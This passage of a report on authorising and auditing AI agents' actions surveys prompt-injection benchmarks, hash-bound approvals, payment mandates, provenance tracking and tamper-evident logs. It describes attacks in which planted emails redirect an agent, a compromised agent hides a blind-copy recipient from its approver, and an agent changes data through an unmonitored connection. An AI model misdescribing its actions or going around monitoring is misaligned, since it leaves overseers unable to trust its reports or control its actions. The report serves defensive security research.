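South et al. and Nagabhushanaradhya describe designs but do not test them. Tests of the other two systems mostly measured how well those systems block attacks. Both sets of tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. The table also includes results from InjecAgent, a similar benchmark.

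| System and test | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Muruaga, AgentDojo, leaking data or money | 75–100%, depending on the area | 0% |
| Muruaga, AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Muruaga, AgentDojo, manipulating data | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
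| AgentCap, InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

The two systems' results aren't comparable. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attacker already controlled the model, while in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tests the model could follow the hidden instructions or ignore them.

Both systems also blocked some legitimate work. On AgentDojo, AgentCap lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4, in single runs. Muruaga's system lowered the completion rate for users' tasks when agents were under attack, by 8.6 points if a simulated person could approve risky actions and 13.9 points if nobody could.

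Muruaga's results on InjecAgent are more worrying for the supplier case. The system stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm succeeded. These attacks needed only one action of a permitted type, and the system doesn't check the values in a call. Replacing an account number during a permitted edit is the same kind of attack. Blocking theft also depended on a complete list of forbidden combinations, and when Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded.

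There is much less evidence on delegation itself. Muruaga tried 99 constructed scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and the system correctly allowed 23 and refused 76. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a three-level chain took about 0.15 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. But each system's developers wrote its delegation tests, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao left delegation between separately run organisations to future work.

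None of these tests had auditors work out from the logs who had acted, and for whom. A direct test could use runs with several users, shared agents and sub-agents, and count how often auditors identified the right agent and the right principal. It should include some calls that pass through older systems with a shared API key, since the log is most likely to identify the wrong party, or nobody, for those calls.

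## How does a record show that a particular action was authorised?

A valid token lets the purchasing agent perform a kind of action, such as editing supplier rows, but it doesn't show that anyone approved the new bank account in version 19.

A recorded click may not be much better evidence of authorisation. The agent might have asked in its chat window, "Shall I update the supplier's details?", and the log might show that someone clicked "Yes". But the agent wrote the question and left out the account number, and anyone with access to the chat could have answered. The company needs an approval that covers this one action with its exact arguments.

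### What makes an approval good evidence?

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a test with two conditions. Someone who has taken control of the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must fix exactly what will run. The second condition follows European payment rules, under which a payer's approval code works only for the amount and payee that the payer saw.

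Confirmation in a chat can easily fail the first condition. Kodathala and colleagues describe an agent that asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner.

Moving the approval to a separate device doesn't help if the agent still writes the text that the approver reads. In one test, a compromised agent emailed a report to the user's boss, as the user had asked, but added a blind copy to another address and left it out of its description of the email. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when they saw only this description, but all refused when they saw one generated from the call itself, which listed both recipients.

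### How a hash ties an approval to one action

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called ASU that meets both conditions:

1. The agent sends its proposed call to a gateway, which runs on a machine the agent can't control.
2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, so that the same call always produces the same text, and computes its hash.
3. The gateway stores the call and shows the approver a description of it on a phone. The agent's own explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted.
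4. If the person approves, the phone signs a value that includes the hash.
5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent has meanwhile sent different arguments, the gateway refuses.

In simplified form, the phone signs

$$c = H(\mathrm{id},\, h,\, n,\, g), \qquad h = H(\mathrm{standard\ form\ of\ the\ call})$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $\mathrm{id}$ identifies the approval, $n$ is a random number, and $g$ is the hash of any standing permission the person grants at the same time.

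If someone had approved only a new address and the agent had added a bank account number, $h$ would have changed and the gateway would have refused the write. If the agent had sent the approved call twice, the gateway would have found the approval already used. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, has a similar one-use permit and counts it as used even if the tool fails. A retry needs a new permit, so an auditor can match each attempt to its own approval.

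In scripted tests, attackers who changed the arguments after approval, or reused an old approval, succeeded every time when the approval covered only a run or session, but never against ASU. When the agent lied about what it was doing, attacks succeeded 54% of the time if the approver saw the agent's description and 3% if the approver saw the gateway's. These approvers were simulated and compared the description with the task, so the figures don't show how often real people would notice.

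Language models acting as approvers refused 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's. With the gateway's description, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text.

The phone signs the hash but doesn't display it, so the signature proves only what the phone signed. To establish what the person saw, an auditor has to trust the page that the gateway displayed.

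Ordinary tools for building agents offer much less. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten and, from reading the software, found none that produces an approval record an outsider can verify. Most store an approval as an unsigned flag, which anyone with write access to the stored run could set. Of the eight approval mechanisms they could test, three resisted changes to an action's arguments after approval, one resisted them only partly, and four allowed them. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier state of the run allowed an action approved once to execute twice.

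### Signed mandates for payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed approvals, called mandates, for purchases by agents. Under its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant first signs a description of the finished order. A Checkout Mandate then shows the merchant that the agent may buy this order, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed order, so neither is valid for a different order.

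A closed mandate covers one finished order, while an open mandate contains only limits, such as a maximum price. A user who is present sees the order and approves the closed mandates. If the user will be away, they approve open mandates in advance, and the agent then signs the closed ones with its own key. The merchant and payment companies check that the order is within the limits.

A closed mandate that the user approved is evidence that they agreed to that purchase. An open mandate followed by the agent's signature shows that the user permitted a kind of purchase and the agent chose this one. For both kinds of mandate, the merchant and the payment processor return receipts whether they accept or reject it. In a dispute, an auditor can recompute the hashes to check that the mandates and receipts refer to the same order.

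The first version of AP2 did not fully prevent the misuse of mandates. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on a system that checked only a mandate's signature and expiry time. The system stopped none of the attempts to reuse a mandate or present it in a different context. They then added a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted scope, along with a single-use number. The new checks stopped every simulated attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second.

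One of version 0.2's defences against reuse is a rule that forbids the shopping agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But AP2 treats that agent as a possible attacker, so the companies that receive mandates also need to enforce the limit. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, version 0.2 rejected every attempt to change what a mandate covered. Its sample approval screen was weaker because it showed a name the merchant had chosen, not the separate identifier the mandate relied on, so two different payees could look the same to the user.

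A valid mandate can also record a purchase that the user didn't intend. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Mandate* that the signatures protect the transaction only after signing. An attacker who manipulates the product data or tool results beforehand may obtain a genuine signature for the wrong purchase. They demonstrated such attacks on a test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available.

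Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a protocol from their company, ChainIT, that is closer to the supplier case. It covers bank transfers by people as well as agents. Suppose two people must approve a $60,000 transfer to a supplier. The system hashes the payer, destination account, amount, purpose and other details, and both people approve the same hash. It then issues a credential that works once and lasts seconds to minutes. Before sending the transfer, the payment software recomputes the hash from the payment instruction and blocks the transfer if the hashes differ. If someone changes the destination account after the first approval, both people have to approve again.

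That check wouldn't catch an account number that was already wrong when someone prepared the transfer. If the agent had written version 19 a week earlier, the approvals and the payment would all contain the same fraudulent account. The protocol treats a changed destination as high risk and requires a person to approve it, but that person has to notice the fraud. The company would do better to require approval for the change to the supplier row as well.

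The approver must also have the authority to approve the action. Blackburn and colleagues describe a protocol that keeps a versioned record of who may approve what, so an auditor can look up the approver's powers on the day of the approval. They illustrate the protocol with a scenario but report no tests of it, and they acknowledge that it can't stop fraudsters from deceiving an authorised person about an invoice.

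### Recording decisions, including refusals

A service that accepts a token often keeps no signed record of the decision. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes a "Permit" that the system signs before it sends a request. The Permit includes a hash of the authorised request, and a later Closure Record includes a hash of the request the system sent, so an auditor can compare the two. The existing software for Permits doesn't yet fill in who the agent was acting for, so a Permit for version 19 would identify the purchasing agent but not the employee.

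*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) recommends keeping a signed record of every decision, including refusals. Most audit systems create an entry only when an action happens, so they don't record refused actions. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the IETF and has no standing as a standard.

Suppose the purchasing agent had first tried to change only the account number and a gateway had refused. A record that combines these proposals with the policy version from Blackburn and colleagues might contain:

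| Field | Constructed entry | What it tells an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Hash and full copy of the call, including the new account number | What the agent tried to do |
| Decision and reason | Refused, no second approver | Why the attempt failed |
| Policy version | Bank-details rule, version 4 | Which rule the gateway applied |
| Time of decision and of signature | 10:05:12 for both | Whether someone prepared the record afterwards |
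| Expiry | Not applicable to a refusal; two minutes for an approval | Whether an approval was still usable |
| Enforcement | The gateway also blocks refused calls | Whether the refusal could have stopped the write |
| Later events | Expired, used or revoked, with times | What became of the decision |

With this entry, an auditor could recognise a later call with the same account number as a way around the rule. B also recommends an entry when a request starts waiting for approval, because a request that nobody answers would otherwise leave no record.

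Matching records don't prove that the approval came first. Someone in finance could approve the new account after the write, and the account numbers would still match. Timestamps help establish the order only if the auditor trusts both clocks. B solves this by creating an unpredictable value at the moment of approval and making the database reject any write without it. If the record of the write contains that value, the approval must have come first. The value must be usable only once, or one approval could appear to justify many writes. It also needs an expiry time, because it proves the order of events but not how long the agent waited.

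### When permission changes before the action

A genuine approval may be out of date by the time the agent uses it. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a test in which one agent session read a file and queued a change for approval. Another session then edited the file. The software checked that the approval was still valid for that user, file and type of operation, but didn't check the file's version, so the approved change overwrote the newer work. The same could happen if someone approved a change to version 17 of the supplier row after the clerk had created version 18.

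A database could prevent this by refusing a write if the row has changed, provided that it checks and writes in a single step so that nobody can save a change in between. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) suggests that an agent's permission include the policy version, an expiry time and a hash of the data the agent read, so that the permission stops working if the data changes.

The employee might also withdraw permission during a task. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares checking permission at the start of a task, at each access to data and before the system returns results. A check at the start misses any later withdrawal. A check at each access catches it but may stop the task halfway, and someone may have to undo part of the work.

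Expiry times are a poor substitute for these checks when agents work quickly. If an agent makes 10 writes a second and its token has five minutes left when the employee withdraws permission, it can make another 3,000 writes. The paper cites an analysis in which limiting the number of operations between checks reduced unauthorised operations 120-fold. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) varies the checks by risk. High-risk tools need a fresh check for every call, medium-risk tools need one at regular intervals, and low-risk tools need only an audit afterwards. A change of bank details would belong in the high-risk group.

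The log should show an auditor which version of the permission the agent used and the result of the last revocation check, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends. It should also show how far the action had progressed when the permission ended, because revocation can stop an email still waiting to be sent but can't recall one that has arrived.

Standing approvals can outlast their purpose if nobody revokes them. An employee might click "always allow" while the agent tidies supplier rows, and the agent might rely on that click months later. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight production agents and confirmed on three systems that attackers could exploit such leftover permissions. Matching new actions to old approvals more narrowly reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Expiry times don't fully solve it either, because a token may still be valid after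 its task is finished (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026). The record should therefore link each approval to the task it was meant for.

### When the request comes from planted text

An attacker could send the company an email that appears to come from the supplier and tells the agent to change the bank account. If the agent obeyed, its token, its identity and the signature on the log entry would all be genuine. But the employee never asked for the change, so the auditor needs to know which text prompted it.

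The company could start by signing the employee's messages. *aiAuthZ* (2026) attaches a signature, a time and a single-use number to each user message, and bases the authority for each tool call on the latest verified message. An auditor could then be confident that the employee had asked for a new address. But the same message would also be the latest one before the account number changed, so it wouldn't show that the employee had asked for that change too. ASU's approval screen has a field for the origin of a request, but the agent fills it in and the screen labels it as unverified.

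Software can also trace where data came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an external auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both allowed, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

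Their monitor gives each new item $z'$ all the recorded origins of the inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$ that went into it:

$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1) \cup \cdots \cup L(z_k)$$

It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in its authors' own test cases. When it also blocked actions, the share of runs with an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. The rule deliberately counts an input as an origin even if the agent copied nothing from it, so if an agent had read 30 emails before writing the row, all 30 might appear as possible sources of the account number.

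Another approach is to compare the meaning of each step with the original request. Patil tested a language model that looked for contradictions between them. It detected 1.7% of malicious steps at first and 88.3% after training on 190 examples. When an attacker carefully reworded the steps, it detected only 13%. Patil's full system caught every attack on its main benchmark, partly by using fixed lists of permitted calls and outputs. Those lists wouldn't stop a wrong account number in a permitted edit.

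The company can establish what the employee asked for and can often narrow down where a value came from. To test whether the email caused the write, an auditor would still have to rerun the step without the email. The company should therefore save the exact prompt and label each part with its source.

### Is it better to approve every action or a batch?

Asking a person to approve every action produces a complete set of approvals, but people may not read what they approve. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands. A better measure is an Anthropic test, reported by the website Hyrax, in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.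 An automated classifier caught 89%. Anthropic used its data to justify making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the comparison.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. A reviewer who sees 500 requests a day will probably start approving them without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust in the agent.

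People also decide badly when a request leaves out what they need to know. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
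| Arguments, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing reviewers the exact arguments helped, but they still approved more than two in five unsafe requests. The last screen may not have been better than the full log, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points was compatible with no effect. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

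Replacing individual approvals with general rules doesn't seem to help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people a simulated day with an agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who reviewed every action themselves allowed 40.3% of the seven, and about a third of them let the agent read their bank transactions. In another group, a model handled routine actions and referred all seven to the participants, who approved 46.1%.

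A third group wrote standing rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. These participants saw fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but about 60% of the unwanted actions went through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Yan's comparison wasn't fully randomised, because the participants who joined later all went into the standing-rules group.

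Approving a defined batch differs from approving a standing rule because the approver sees every action in advance. For example, someone could approve a list of 40 address changes. Blackburn and colleagues accept a batch approval only if it covers the hash of each transaction. An auditor could then match every write to a change on the list, and the agent couldn't add a forty-first change under that approval.

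None of these experiments tested a defined batch. The closest evidence is Hyrax's report that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. People may examine a plan more closely than a single command, but they may also reject plans because they prefer another approach. A batch is risky because one careless click approves everything in it. Similarly, when Kodathala and colleagues let simulated approvers allow similar actions in future, the success rate of one attack rose from 30% to 70% for careless approvers.

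The purchasing company could reasonably approve address changes in batches and bank details one at a time, with the old and new account numbers shown side by side. Each approval record should include what the approver saw, how long they took and how many other requests they had handled that day. If the approver spent two seconds on the new account number after handling 60 other requests, an auditor should treat the approval as weak evidence that anyone checked the number.

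## What do hash chains and signatures protect?

Somebody at the company can usually edit approval records, tokens and row versions. Suppose a dishonest employee arranged the change of bank account in version 19 and has access to the agent's log. The employee could hide what the agent wrote by editing a few characters. Hash chains and signatures can help an auditor detect such an edit, but they don't prevent it.

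### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it. Real fingerprints are usually 64 characters long, so these short ones are made up:

| Entry | Contents | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads version 17 | None | 7a1c |
| 2 | Agent writes version 19, with an account ending in 4471 | 7a1c | e40b |
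| 3 | Agent reports that it has updated the address | e40b | 93d2 |

The log needs to store only the first three columns, because anyone can calculate the last one from them.

Suppose the employee changes "4471" in entry 2 to "8820", the end of the supplier's old account number. The fingerprint of entry 2 becomes 5f88, but entry 3 still contains e40b. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprints will see that they don't match and know that someone has altered the log, but can't work out the original digits from the mismatch.

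A more careful forger would also replace e40b in entry 3 with 5f88. This changes the fingerprint of entry 3 from 93d2 to c617, but no later entry contains the old value, so the chain looks valid again. A longer log wouldn't help much, since a computer can recalculate a million fingerprints in seconds.

The forgery fails if the company has already given 93d2 to another party, such as its outside auditors, who would calculate c617 and know that something had changed. A fingerprint shared like this is called an external checkpoint. It protects every earlier entry, because each fingerprint depends on all those before it. Later entries are unprotected until the next checkpoint, so if the company shares a fingerprint only at midnight, a forger can rewrite each day's entries until then.

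A checkpoint also protects the end of the log. Without one, the employee could delete entry 3, and entries 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain.

### Signatures and timestamps

The logging software signs entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. A forger who can edit the stored log still needs the private key to sign the altered entries. With that key, the forger can recalculate the chain and sign everything again, so the company should keep the key away from anyone with a reason to change the log.

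Signatures don't replace the chain. If the company signs each entry separately and someone deletes entry 2, the signatures on entries 1 and 3 are still valid, so they don't reveal the deletion. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log can't show that nobody altered it before the signing.

A signature also doesn't prove when someone wrote an entry, because the signer may have set the clock back. Haber and Stornetta (1991) addressed this problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. Inventors had traditionally kept their notes in notebooks with numbered, sewn-in pages, which are hard to alter without leaving signs. For digital documents, Haber and Stornetta proposed that the author send a hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the document.

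A dishonest service could still agree to back-date a document. Haber and Stornetta therefore had the service include details of the previous certificate in each new one. It would then have to fit the back-dated certificate into a sequence that other customers already hold. The only fraud left would be to invent a chain of certificates so long that anyone checking it would give up.

They also proposed a method that needs no central service. The document's hash seeds a random choice of $k$ other users, and each of them signs the hash and the time. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of users are dishonest, a forger has to try about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ hashes to get a group of only dishonest users. With one user in ten dishonest and ten signers per document, that is about 10 billion attempts.

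A timestamp shows only that something existed by a certain time. Even if finance's approval has an earlier trusted timestamp than the log entry for version 19, the agent may have changed the row before the approval and the harness may have logged the change late. The chain shows the order in which the logging software created the entries, because an entry can't contain a fingerprint that doesn't exist yet, but the actions may have happened in a different order.

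### Protecting entries written before a break-in

An agent's log is often on the same machine as the agent, so an attacker who takes over the machine may get both the log and its key. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, dealt with this by changing the key after every entry. An earlier version of the work, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps:

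1. The logging machine and a trusted machine both have a secret starting key, $A_0$.
2. For entry $j$, the logging machine calculates a chain value $Y_j$ from the entry and the previous chain value, $Y_{j-1}$.
3. It uses the current key, $A_j$, to compute an authentication code for $Y_j$. The code works like a signature, but only someone with the same secret key can check it.
4. It calculates the next key, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, where $H$ is a hash function, and permanently deletes $A_j$.

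Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so an attacker who takes over after entry 500 can't recover the keys for entries 1 to 500. The trusted machine can calculate every key from $A_0$ and check the whole log.

The attacker can still write anything from entry 501 onwards and can delete old entries, although the trusted machine will detect the deletion the next time it receives the log. According to Schneier and Kelsey, cryptography can't prevent deletion, and preventing it requires something physical, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

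They also say their method is worthwhile only when the logging machine can't send its entries to the trusted machine continuously. An agent that uses a hosted model has to be online to work, so the purchasing company could copy each entry to another machine straight away. Changing the key would still be useful during an outage.

They also suggest that machines exchange chain values and record them in each other's logs. If the machines keeping the agent's log and the supplier database's log did this every few minutes, a forger would have to alter both logs.

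### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check. To confirm that the first entry belongs to a log of a million entries, an auditor has to recalculate every link up to the latest fingerprint. A Merkle tree makes this much faster by combining the hashes in pairs. For four entries with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the final hash, or root, is

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1,h_2),\,H(h_3,h_4)\big)$$

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry, $h_1$ and the combined hash $H(h_3,h_4)$. The auditor calculates $h_2$ from the entry, combines it with $h_1$, combines the result with $H(h_3,h_4)$, and checks that this gives the root.

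The proof needs two hashes for four entries and one more each time the log doubles in size. For a million entries it needs

$$\lceil \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \rceil = 20$$

hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash takes up 32 bytes. The company could also show the supplier the entry for version 19, and prove that it was in the log, without revealing any other entry.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a logging system built on this idea. In a log of 80 million events, a proof that a particular event was present took up 3 KB, compared with about 800 MB for a hash chain. The system processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing.

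Their system also produces a short proof that an old log is the beginning of a newer one. Auditors need this proof because a dishonest company could keep two versions of its log and show each auditor a different one. Each version would be consistent, so the auditors would detect the fraud only by comparing the roots they had received and asking for this proof. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that at least one auditor is honest, and they require whoever submits an event to pass the new root on to auditors immediately. If the company knows that nobody will check a particular root, it can alter the entries that only that root covers without being detected.

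A company can also publish its roots. Stornetta and co-authors (1992) noted that proving a document existed before a certain time requires an event that is based on the document and that others can observe. Transparency logs, which are Merkle-tree logs that outsiders can check, serve this purpose. Browser makers and others already use them to monitor the certificates that identify websites.

### Four levels of integrity

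Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3. The last column isn't part of their scale.

| Level | Protection | Who could still alter the log undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No means of checking | Anyone who can edit it |
| 1: append-only | The storage system blocks the deletion or reordering of entries | An administrator who can get around the block |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains the hash of the one before | Anyone who can replace the whole chain |
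| 3: signed | Entries or batches have digital signatures | Anyone who has the signing key |

The agent firewall Aegis reaches level 3 by both chaining and signing its entries. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, including the policy check, while a model may take seconds to respond. Few other systems offer such protection. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any cryptographic protection for their records.

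None of the scale's levels requires an external checkpoint, which is a weakness. A chained log at level 2, with a fingerprint stored outside the company every hour, may protect better against a dishonest administrator than a signed log at level 3 whose key is on the same server. The definition of level 3 also doesn't explicitly require a chain, so a log of separately signed entries could qualify even though someone could delete an entry unnoticed.

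*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026), an individual IETF draft, uses a scale that does include checkpoints. It grades records as "standalone", "chained" or "anchored", and a record counts as anchored only if it has a receipt from a transparency log that an auditor can verify. The purchasing company would do best to meet both standards by signing and chaining its entries and having someone else hold regular checkpoints.

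### Three designs for AI records

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies a hash chain to a model's history. The paper's software logs training runs, tests, deployments and settings changes, and managers use a separate command to add approvals, exceptions to the rules and formal statements to the same chain. In one scenario, a bank's AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to find out which version of the model was in use and who had approved it. In the supplier case, such a log could show which model and instructions the purchasing agent was using on the day it wrote version 19.

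The software includes a checker that recalculates the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues say this check also shows whether anyone has cut the log short, but a chain that has lost its last ten entries still passes. To notice the loss, the auditor would need to know from another source how many entries to expect. Their design allows for signatures and external checkpoints, but the working version uses only the chain, so it would be at level 2. They describe the overhead as modest but report no measurements of speed or resistance to attack.

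Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, tested PunkGo, a program that keeps a Merkle-tree log of agents' actions on a personal computer. In one test, Zhang recorded five actions and then edited the third directly in the database. The edited action's hash no longer matched the tree, and the proof failed, as it should. In another test, a separate checking program accepted the proofs for all ten entries in a log.

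The editing test was easy, like changing entry 2 of the supplier log and leaving entry 3 alone. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could stop PunkGo, edit the database and rebuild the tree. PunkGo can export signed roots to serve as external checkpoints, but it doesn't yet have a system for depositing them with a third party.

Recording an action took a median of 1.3 milliseconds or less, and PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for a personal agent. With 10,000 entries, a proof was only 448 bytes. But PunkGo loads every hash in the tree each time it adds an entry or makes a proof, so a test with 100,000 entries was impractically slow. Merkle trees don't require this, and Zhang expects to fix the fault in the software.

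*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another individual IETF draft, proposes a common log format. It requires a hash chain and makes signatures and trusted timestamps optional. When an agent finishes a session, the software calculates one hash for all of it, and the company should store that hash in a separate system. The draft contains examples but no test results.

The format gives each session its own hash chain, so if someone deletes an entire session, the chains for all the others still look valid. An auditor would need the separately stored hashes to notice the loss.

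The format also allows a company to erase personal data without breaking the chain. The company replaces the record with a "tombstone" that contains the reason for the deletion and the original record's hash. The next record still contains the original hash, so the chain doesn't protect the tombstone's text. Someone could replace the entry for version 19 with a tombstone, cite a privacy law as the reason, and later change the reason. An auditor would see that a record was missing but couldn't recover it from the log.

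Sharif also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. Even an intact record would therefore contain only a hash of the new account number, and the company would have to store the number elsewhere.

### What hardware attestation adds

Someone who controls the computer could also replace the logging software with a version that leaves out certain entries. Hardware attestation can help detect this. The company runs the logging software in a protected part of the processor, which is designed so that even the computer's administrator can't read or alter its contents. The processor calculates a hash of the software and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. An auditor then compares this hash with the hash of the approved version. If the two match and the log's signing key exists only inside the protected area, the auditor has good evidence that the approved software signed the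 entries.

This evidence depends on the chip. Crosby and Wallach note that trusted hardware has to withstand an attacker with complete physical access, and they prefer proofs that outsiders can check. The company would still need external checkpoints, because an administrator might be able to restart the software with an older copy of the log. Zhang says PunkGo would need both attestation and checkpoints to resist someone with full control of the computer, and leaves both for future work.

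The approved software may have bugs, and it may receive false information. If the harness reports an address change and leaves out the new account number, the attested software will sign and store that incomplete report. Rampalli makes the same point about chains and signatures, which protect the contents of a record but don't show that the record was truthful when the system made it.

### Events that nobody entered

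PunkGo passed what Zhang describes as a completeness test. Of 20 attempted actions, it recorded all 15 that were within the agent's permissions and deliberately left out the five it rejected. But the agent carries out its actions itself and then reports them to PunkGo, so if it changes a file and doesn't report it, PunkGo can't record the change.

The same could happen with the supplier row if the purchasing agent changed the address through the harness but changed the account number through a second database connection that the harness didn't monitor. The log would contain only the address change. Every link and signature would still be valid, and the latest fingerprint would match the one held by the outside auditors. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the omission, because the software numbers only the events it receives. To find the missing change, an auditor would have to compare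 the log with another source, such as the database's own history of the row.

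## Who should write the record, and at what point?

The harness usually writes an agent's log, so the auditor's only account of a run comes from the software that ran the agent. The purchasing company could also record events at a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the operating system, in the supplier database, or at the company that hosts the model.

### What each capture point sees

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses |
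|---|---|---|
| Harness | The prompt, the model's replies, tool calls and results, approvals | Actions that go around it, and its own faults |
| Gateway | Each call sent through it, with the arguments and the result | Most of the agent's context, and calls that take another route |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections on the agent's machine | The purpose of an action, and usually what a remote service changed |
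| Supplier database | Every write to the row, by any route | Why the agent made the change |
| Model provider | Every prompt sent to the model and every reply | Whether the harness carried out a call, and what the call changed |

The harness is the only one of the five that can fully record what happens to the agent's context. For example, Shah and Kathrotia propose that when the harness summarises a long conversation, it save the list of the user's constraints as it stood before and after the summary. This requires no change to the model.

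*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a gateway that observes every tool call and attaches an identifier for the delegation behind it. The gateway needs no access to the prompt or the model's reasoning. The paper argues against relying on recording software inside the agent, because agents differ and someone may misconfigure or tamper with them.

But a gateway can't record a call that goes around it. *guardscope* (2026) found, with real agents and controls, that a check covers only the channels that cross its position. The company therefore has to close the other routes. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes one way to do this. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and makes its network connections and file changes pass through software on the host. Box still doesn't check each program that a command starts. It records what those programs do only when they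 try to reach the network or when their file changes leave the virtual machine.

An operating system can record activity that never reaches a gateway. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) lists several tools for this, including auditd, which records programs' requests to the system and can watch chosen files. Zhang points out that auditd can show that a program wrote to a file but can't connect the write to an agent's task. Its records are still useful for a coding agent, which mostly changes local files. For the purchasing agent, they would show a connection to the database server but not the new account number.

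The supplier database is the best place to record version 19. It would record a write made through a second connection that the harness didn't monitor, and it could also save the old values. But it wouldn't contain the employee's request or the email, so the auditor would also need the harness's log.

The company can record data at several points if it can match the entries. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that takes data from inside the agent's software and from proxies in front of its tools and model. The recorder gives the network entries a shared call identifier. Without this identifier, an auditor might count one write as two. But if all the data goes into one recorder, whoever controls it can still change the whole record.

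### How much delay does a gateway add?

Aegis, the agent firewall from *Auditable Agents*, checks each tool call before it runs. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Nian and colleagues found that its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and that 99% of the delays were 23.1 milliseconds or less.

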